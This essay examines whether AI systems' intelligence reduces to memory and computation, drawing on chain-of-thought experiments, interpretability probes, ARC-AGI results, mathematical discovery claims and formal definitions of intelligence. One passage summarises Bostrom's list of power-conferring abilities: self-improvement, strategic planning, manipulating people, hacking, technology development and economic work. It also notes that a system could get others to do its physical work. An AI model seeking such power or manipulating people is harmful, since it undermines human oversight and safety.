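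The theorem specifies when all the steps have appeared, not whether a network will learn and recombine them. To test that, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial routes of this kind. The number of examples the networks needed grew in proportion to the number of steps. Some networks learned more than 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them, which they could not have done by storing the routes.

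The networks were much worse at finding steps whose appearance changed. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the symbols according to their position, so the same underlying step looked different early and late in a route. The networks needed about as many examples as if each version were a separate step. They recombined what appeared in the text but didn't find the simpler pattern behind it.

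### Solving for x with and without notes

To see what this means for language models, Nadgir and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122.

One version learned to write the new equation after every operation. It subtracts 10 from both sides and writes −4(2x + 13) = −132, divides by −4 and writes 2x + 13 = 33, subtracts 13 and writes 2x = 20, then divides by 2 and writes x = 10. Each line contains everything needed for the next. Another version learned to write only the operations (subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2) and then the answer, so it has to get from −122 to 10 without writing down −132, 33 or 20.

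The version that wrote out the equations solved 97.3% of the test problems, the version that wrote only operations solved 58.7%, and a third version, which answered immediately, solved 56.4%. So nearly all the benefit came from recording the results of the operations. Length doesn't explain the difference. On a second task, about who believes what in a story, a model that kept a running record of the situation got 86.6% right. A model that restated each line and what it had changed got 43.8%, though it wrote about three-quarters as much.

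Writing out the equations made the model easier to disrupt. The researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which doesn't change the solution but which the model has to take into account. In their example, the model subtracts the 5 again and still reaches x = 10, but it often failed to recover. With a 30% chance of replacement at each operation, the model that wrote equations gave 190 correct answers, compared with 428 for the version that wrote only operations. About two-thirds of the 190 were on problems where no random operation had been inserted. The model also tended to carry its own mistakes from one equation to the next. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it usually went on to solve that one.

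The other version's robustness may not be a strength, however. If its answers stay right when someone interferes with its steps, the answers probably don't come from those steps. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. Nadgir and colleagues recommend training models to record the state moderately often, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

They also tested two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, without training them for the purpose. They let each model see only the question and the most recent tokens of its chain of thought as it wrote. The table shows how many recent tokens the models needed to keep 75% of their normal accuracy.

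| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Typical length of a correct chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 70 | 40 | about 1,000 or more |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 400 | 400 | about 4,000 or more |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 | 600 | about 6,000 or more |

On these tests, the models rely mostly on what they have just written. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B access to the same number of tokens picked at random from its earlier text, and its accuracy collapsed. This control is rather weak, because a model without access to the words it has just written will have trouble finishing even a sentence. The window may also not fully exclude older text, because in networks with restricted attention each layer can usually pass information along from slightly further back. Over 40 layers, text from well before the last 70 tokens could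 still have an effect.

The theory shows why "it only matches patterns" and "it reasons" can both be true of the same model. The model may choose each step by recognizing which operation to apply to the current equation, while the whole series of steps solves an equation that nobody has written before. The theory explains how a model can combine steps from its training data in new ways, but not how it could come up with a step that wasn't in that data.

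### Is there a switch between remembering and reasoning?

Some researchers have looked for a more direct sign of which method a model is using. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that call for memory, such as the capital of the USA. They averaged the points for each group and drew an arrow from the memory average to the reasoning average. In four families of models with seven to nine billion weights, a point's position along this arrow separated the two kinds of question.

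They then pushed the activations along the arrow while the models answered questions, towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for the others. This usually helped, but by very different amounts. On reasoning questions from one multiple-choice exam, the score of Google's Gemma 2 rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, while that of a model from the French company Mistral rose only from 20.8% to 21.7%.

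Questions that call for reasoning also differ from factual ones in many other ways, such as containing more numbers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 400 questions of similar length in a very small Qwen model. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a simple program using only the words in each question reached 96%. The direction may therefore mostly reflect what a question is about.

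Hong and colleagues report one result that this objection doesn't easily explain. They compared GSM8K problems with the altered versions from GSM-Symbolic, which have the same subject and style. Pushing the models towards memory hurt performance more on the altered problems than on the originals, as we would expect if the models had partly memorised the originals. This is better evidence than the separation of the two groups, because these problems differ mainly in how familiar they are.

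The dispute in 2026 is partly about whether the arrow stays fixed. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed the arrow once, before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. During training, they gave extra reward to varied answers on the reasoning side of the arrow and less to those on the memory side. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights scored 68.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 64.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 67.0% with the best rival method. On a harder exam, a larger model beat the best rival by 2.6 percentage points, but the exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem.

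Nabi found that after reinforcement learning, the direction separating the two groups of questions had rotated by about 63° on average, though the new direction separated them just as well. The cosine of that angle was 0.453, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is a large change, but two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions almost always have a cosine very near 0, so the old direction kept some of its meaning. Nabi also points out that a direction can be useful in training even if it drifts, so the two results are compatible.

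In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3-14B to tell apart three types of reasoning, and it was right every time. When they removed the information about which dataset a question came from, how many answer options it had and how long the response was, the classifier did no better than chance. But all the questions of each type came from a single dataset, so removing the information about the dataset also removed the information about the type. The classifier would have failed even if the model did reason in three different ways. The experiment shows that the perfect score is not evidence of different ways of reasoning, but it leaves open whether the model has them.

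Sahoo and colleagues also pushed activations from one type of reasoning towards another, but five of 20 pushes in random directions worked at least as well. Their three types were all kinds of reasoning, so this doesn't refute Hong and colleagues, but anyone claiming to have found a switch between recall and reasoning should run the same kind of control. So far, there is reasonable evidence that models handle typical recall and typical reasoning somewhat differently. There is much less evidence that one direction controls which they do, and the mixture of recall and inference in the Dallas example makes a simple switch look unlikely.

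### Finding a feature and finding its use

Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to three language models with at most 1.5 billion weights. The models became much better at choosing good moves. In the best model, the main internal change was that the middle layers represented the stage of the game much more strongly. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, were still represented only weakly. When a board was rotated or reflected, the models chose the matching move only a little over half the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of information that was plain in the prompt, rather than to develop more abstract representations of the game.

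But the prominent features in the middle layers did not decide the move. Nagar and Tan took pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from the model's run on one board into its run on the other. Doing this at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. At layer 25 of 28, it made the model switch to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs.

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, and from problems that researchers chose because they expected clear results. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even the successful explanations leave out much of the computation. We can be confident that stored answers, heuristics and general procedures all occur in trained networks, but we don't know how often a large model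 uses each.

Long chains of thought are even harder to study this way. Nagar and Tan recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and they note that this would miss any computation that happens while the model writes. With the equation solver, recording only at that point would have missed −132, 33 and 20.

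## Can systems built this way deal with what is new?

The equation solver reached x = 10 by putting familiar steps into a new order. The most serious objection to the narrow conception is that intelligence shows in situations where memory holds nothing relevant and no known rule applies. Recognition, memory and rules all carry something over from the past, so a system made of them should get stuck in such situations.

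Descartes made a similar objection in 1637. He allowed that machines might do some things as well as people or better, but thought they would fail at others, because a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action and could never have enough of them for everything that happens in life. This is a good argument against a lookup table, but a much weaker one against a machine that learns. People also need past experience, since nobody can deal with a situation that is unlike earlier ones in every respect. So it makes more sense to ask how far a system can go beyond what it already knows, and how much practice it needs to do so.

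### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a definition of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers. In the 1960s, for example, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that the developers of such programs can work out the abstract solution themselves and write it into the code.

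He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, the credit a system earns for learning one task to a given standard is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is high when a method that handles all the practice examples would still need large changes to handle the real task.

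Suppose two learners end up equally good at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000. On their final scores they are equal. Say the difficulty is 0.6 and both began with priors of 0.1, but the first learner's experience comes to 0.2 and the second's to 1.1, because the second had to meet the same lessons again and again. Their credits are

0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5,

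so the first learner did four times as well. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones for a large model. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can find that length.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. A classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, and in 2019 he thought arguably no AI system had achieved this. The highest degree is the ability to take on entirely new kinds of task, which he found only in people and perhaps some other animals. He counts a situation as fully new only if neither the system nor its developers have met it before.

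*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday idea reduces to it. That seems right. We would hardly call a doctor unintelligent because she took longer than her classmates to become brilliant. The definition also adds no ingredient to the narrow conception's four. It sets a standard of performance, and a system made entirely of memory and computation might meet it.

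### Nine copies of a square

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as what an object is and how to count.

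In one of the public puzzles, the input is a 3 × 3 grid in which some cells are black and the rest share one colour. The output is 9 × 9. A solver might first notice that the output divides into nine blocks the size of the input, and that each block is either entirely black or a copy of the input. The solver might then compare the examples and see that the copies always appear in the same positions as the input's coloured cells. The rule is therefore to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and each black cell with a black block.

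In the test grid, the first and third cells of the top and middle rows are coloured, as are the first two cells of the bottom row. With six coloured cells in the grid, the answer contains six copies of it, which have 36 coloured cells in all. The solver has to get all 81 cells of the answer right.

A person usually sees the rule within a minute. For several years the best AI systems did poorly on such puzzles, but by 2026 their scores were close to the maximum on the first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's results pages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

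### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, work out their effects, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At release, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% under the scoring that ARC Prize revised in April.

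In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses on unpublished games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

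| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Under the Standard harness, Astra is somewhat like an amnesic patient with a notebook. Letting it keep its earlier reasoning raised its score by at least 35 percentage points at every level of effort. Much of Astra's apparent lack of intelligence was therefore a lack of memory, which gives some support to the narrow conception. But memory helped only because Astra had worked out something worth remembering. ARC Prize considers the Standard score the fair way to compare different companies' models, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence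 (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

### Fluid ability, practice or brute force?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in these unfamiliar games, and about 52% fewer per level on average, so it didn't succeed by trying enormous numbers of moves. The people were members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. The median covers only those who finished the level, so the comparison isn't rigged in Astra's favour. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

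Astra can also search without acting, by thinking through moves in its own model of the game. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote search programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Search clearly helped, but Astra could search the maze only after working out the maze's rules.

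All this was expensive. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent to get the 99.9% score would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But Astra's score didn't rise because more was spent. Within each harness, its best or nearly best results were also among the cheapest, because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns.

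Astra can't have memorised solutions to unpublished games, but it may have practised on similar ones. OpenAI has known the format since March, and any developer could build thousands of them to train on. Chollet made this complaint in 2019 about tests that cover many tasks known in advance. In his formula, such practice belongs in the denominator, along with the rest of Astra's training, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions Astra takes during the test. The human players also had years of experience handling objects and perhaps playing video games. So the score shows that Astra learns a new game very efficiently given its background, but not how efficiently it acquired that background.

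A model may give the correct answer even if its grasp of the rule is fragile. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 have learned each rule well enough to reuse it in closely related cases. For instance, someone who understands the puzzle of the nine blocks should also be able to solve it with a 4 × 4 input and a 16 × 16 output.

In a post that Chollet and others reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. This caution is reasonable, and ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But this is the third ARC test on which models have gone from very low scores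 to very high ones. Astra seems to have a good deal of fluid intelligence, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

### Where new ideas come from

The designers of the games already knew the solutions. In research, a system has to find something nobody knows. That is closer to originating something, which Lovelace said the engine couldn't do.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, such as a new chess opening or another fugue in Bach's style. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that consistent geometries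 remained. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, so a child who rediscovers a theorem may be as creative as the person who first proved it.

Combining ideas can produce things that nobody has thought of, if there is a good way of checking the results. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called FunSearch that does this. One problem they tested it on uses an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The task is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. FunSearch gave a language model some programs that had already built fairly large sets and prompted it to write a better one. A computer ran each new program, threw out invalid results, scored the rest by size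 and fed the best programs back to the model. Most of the programs were useless, but one built a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

The language model wrote programs but couldn't tell which were good. A checker that couldn't write programs itself scored them, and together they found something new to mathematics. Evolution similarly produced eyes and wings through variation and selection, without understanding. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, which matters for how much credit the machine deserves. The method also depends on reliable checking that takes little effort, which exists for mathematical constructions and computer code but not for most theories of history.

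It may not reach transformational creativity so easily. Any program can drop an assumption, but most systems with a missing assumption are dull or inconsistent, and it takes judgement to see which are worth years of work. Boden thought that programs could transform their own rules to some extent, but that they had more difficulty evaluating the results.

### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

Mathematics provides unusually good tests of discovery because a computer can check a complete proof. The twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 of them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 that were open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included only problems whose solution, if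 found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 and use programs for algebra. It has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the original statement, so a system can't succeed by changing the question.

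One of the five systems tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%. The score is low and imprecise, with a standard error of about two percentage points, but even two such proofs are hard to reconcile with the ceiling claim. No proof of either statement was known before the test, so Astra can't have recalled one, and no clerk, calculator or quiz champion could have found one. The 66 failures don't establish a fixed limit, since they show only what Astra couldn't do in one attempt for $300.

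By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the test, counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and notes that many of them came from a single OpenAI release in October.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families, or roughly one for every eleven problems. Each family may include several proofs or consequences of one discovery. Most results followed a fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some of the best-known results did not follow it, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose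 text people edited to make it easier to read.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The small share withdrawn reflects only the errors that people found almost at once, and specialists can take months to check a single major proof.

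The results with Lean proofs are much more trustworthy than the rest. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For those, the main remaining risks are that the Lean statement doesn't capture the original problem or that the result isn't new. People have to check the other 58%, and OpenAI has warned that they may contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release haven't endorsed the findings, and that the company didn't publish its prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much help the model received.

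A correct proof can also rely more on other people's ideas than it first appears to. In August OpenAI published ten results from Astra on problems where, it said, the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. In September OpenAI announced that its unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

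Failing to cite other people's ideas is a serious fault in a researcher, but it doesn't make the resulting proof a case of recall. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing ideas, and finding which ones fit together is often the hard part. These results look like combinational and exploratory creativity at a high level. Showing that the models are capable of transformational creativity would require different evidence, such as a new concept that other mathematicians adopt because it helps them with their own problems. Such evidence will take time to appear, and unclear writing could delay it. 24tv.ua describes a mathematician who found one of the manuscripts, on a problem that had long interested him, so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a referee.

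### Can a machine form a hypothesis?

A mathematician usually starts with a statement to prove, but a scientist often starts with a puzzling observation and has to think of an explanation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abduction. In his account, we observe a surprising fact, realise that some hypothesis, if true, would make it unsurprising, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that intelligence depends on abduction and that nobody knows how to program it.

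The claim has to be about inventing an explanation that isn't on any list, since MYCIN could choose among known explanations when it identified bacteria. The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic argument for the claim in 1966. He argued that scientific theories use concepts, such as the atom, that don't appear in the observations they explain, so no mechanical rule can lead from the observations to the theory.

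Hempel was right that no procedure is guaranteed to find the correct theory, because indefinitely many theories fit any set of observations. But scientists don't have one either. A simple, fallible procedure is to write down every hypothesis that some notation allows, shortest first, and test each against the data. With 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of length 20, so testing them all would take far too long. As in Newell and Simon's account of problem solving, the hard part is deciding what to try first.

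Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues showed in the 1970s and 1980s that simple rules of thumb can sometimes deal with what is new. Their program BACON looked for laws in numerical data. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. The table shows how this leads to Kepler's third law, where D is a planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit, both relative to the Earth's.

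| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

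Critics replied that BACON's programmers had done the difficult part by giving it the right two columns of data. Kepler had to decide that distances and periods mattered, rather than, say, the planets' colours or astrological influence. This is a fair criticism of BACON, and Chollet would count those two columns among its priors. It is less convincing against Astra, which received only the changing picture of an unfamiliar game and had to work out what the objects were, which of them mattered and what rules would explain their behaviour. This is abduction on a small scale, although each hypothesis was easy to test and somebody had designed the games so that a short set of rules would explain everything.

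### Repeats in a virus

There is no such assurance in biology. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the work.

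The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claimed Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein as parts of a larger system. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed this claim in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said that the finding matched his own team's research, which the team had been sharing with Claude.

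Two groups can easily find the same thing in the same DNA. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The Copenhagen team's priority would then affect who deserves the credit, but not whether Claude made the discovery independently. If the team's conversations had reached the model, for example through its training data, the finding might be partly recall. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the team first used Claude. If that version found the same repeats, recall would be a poor explanation.

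Even if Claude found the repeats unaided, it had done only the first half of what Peirce describes, which is to observe a surprising fact. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the system's function is still unknown, so neither Claude nor the scientists have yet found a hypothesis that explains why the repeats are there.

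## Which sorts of intelligence matter for AI capability, and do they fit the narrow conception?

Finding out what Claude's enzyme system does will probably take months of laboratory work and many decisions about which experiments are worth doing. Puzzles and proofs test very little of the ability this work requires, so researchers have proposed broader conceptions of intelligence for judging what AI systems can achieve.

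### Goals in a wide range of environments

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most general conception of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. After comparing definitions by psychologists and others, they concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The agent doesn't need to understand instructions, because it can learn the task from the rewards, as a dog does when trained with biscuits.

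Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in a set E.

- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
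- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. For example, Wittgenstein's series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits a complicated formula that gives 58 as the next number, but a test would count only 10 as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's formula does assume that simple environments deserve the most weight, and someone with a different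 assumption could rank the same agents differently.

Like Chollet's measure, Υ depends on the length of a shortest program, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they acknowledge that building a practical test is not straightforward.

The formula can still rank some simple agents. Deep Blue scores below a basic program that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best one, because Deep Blue earns almost nothing outside chess. The basic program scores higher if it also remembers the previous turn, and higher again if it looks ahead. Looking ahead helps, for example, when an agent can either rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for no reward and get a larger one by sliding down. Over the first two turns, resting earns 1/32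 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0 + 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward will normally rest, while one that considers the next two will climb.

These agents become more intelligent through more memory and a little search, which the narrow conception allows. Like Chollet's definition, the formula only sets a standard of performance, so it neither supports nor contradicts the composition claim. It does contradict the idea that fast arithmetic and a good memory are signs of intelligence in a machine. Legg and Hutter call such tasks trivial for machines and say they don't meaningfully test a machine's intelligence.

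The formula is less useful for deciding which abilities matter to us. If describing hospital work took a million bits, being an excellent doctor would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

### Abilities that bring power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would give an AI system great power if it far surpassed people at them: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically for distant goals, manipulating people, hacking computers, developing new technology, and doing economically valuable work. A system with the first ability might use it to acquire the other five. Bostrom warned readers not to expect a machine with book learning but no social sense just because computers at the time were like that.

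Physical skill isn't on the list. A system that could earn money or persuade people could get others to do its physical work, so it might be powerful while lacking abilities that every healthy child has. The list also doesn't specify any mechanism. If a system could plan a successful election campaign by recognising situations and calculating probabilities, it would have the ability Bostrom was concerned about.

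### A zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. It scores AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores correlate.

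| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's largest gap was in memory, which is one of the abilities on the narrow conception's list. It got only 8 of 30 points for the three kinds of memory, but 7 of 10 for reasoning about new problems. People who think computers have excellent memories and can't reason would expect the opposite. Both models scored zero on storage, which means learning from recent experience and keeping what was learned. One example task is to format a balance sheet according to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week.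 Any laptop can store a recording of that conversation, but the model also has to apply the standard at the right moment without a reminder.

Developers work around the gap by giving a model a very long text, such as all of a program's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that they take a lot of computation and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

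The total is harder to interpret than the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but they add up the ten scores, so a system with no long-term storage could still reach 90%. If they had multiplied the scores, GPT-5's total would have been zero. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of the theory behind their definition has 16 broad abilities, and that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones.

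### Strange intelligence

A profile this uneven is rare among people but may be normal for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems will keep combining superhuman strengths with mistakes that few people would make. They reject a single scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence because they see no principled way to weight the many possible goals and environments.

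If they are right, we can infer little about the rest of a system's abilities from a single result. In people, a high IQ score suggests other abilities because these tend to occur together, but a language model might get the score without having them. One absurd mistake also doesn't refute a claim of high intelligence. Image classifiers can go wrong after changes to a picture that people can't see, and critics have taken this as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that doesn't fall for them.

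This is a useful warning, but tests of AI do have some predictive value. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that AI systems' capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used to train them. A model that does better than its predecessor on one exam will therefore usually do better on others. Exam results are a less reliable guide to very different kinds of work, such as running a project for a month.

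### Working for hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The model's time horizon is the human working time of a task that it completes half the time. The curve has roughly the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−bd)),

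where P is the chance of success, d is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon, and b sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the horizon is four hours and b is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the model succeeds 77% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks of about 48 minutes. A four-hour horizon is therefore a long way from being able to hand over half a day's work and rely on the result.

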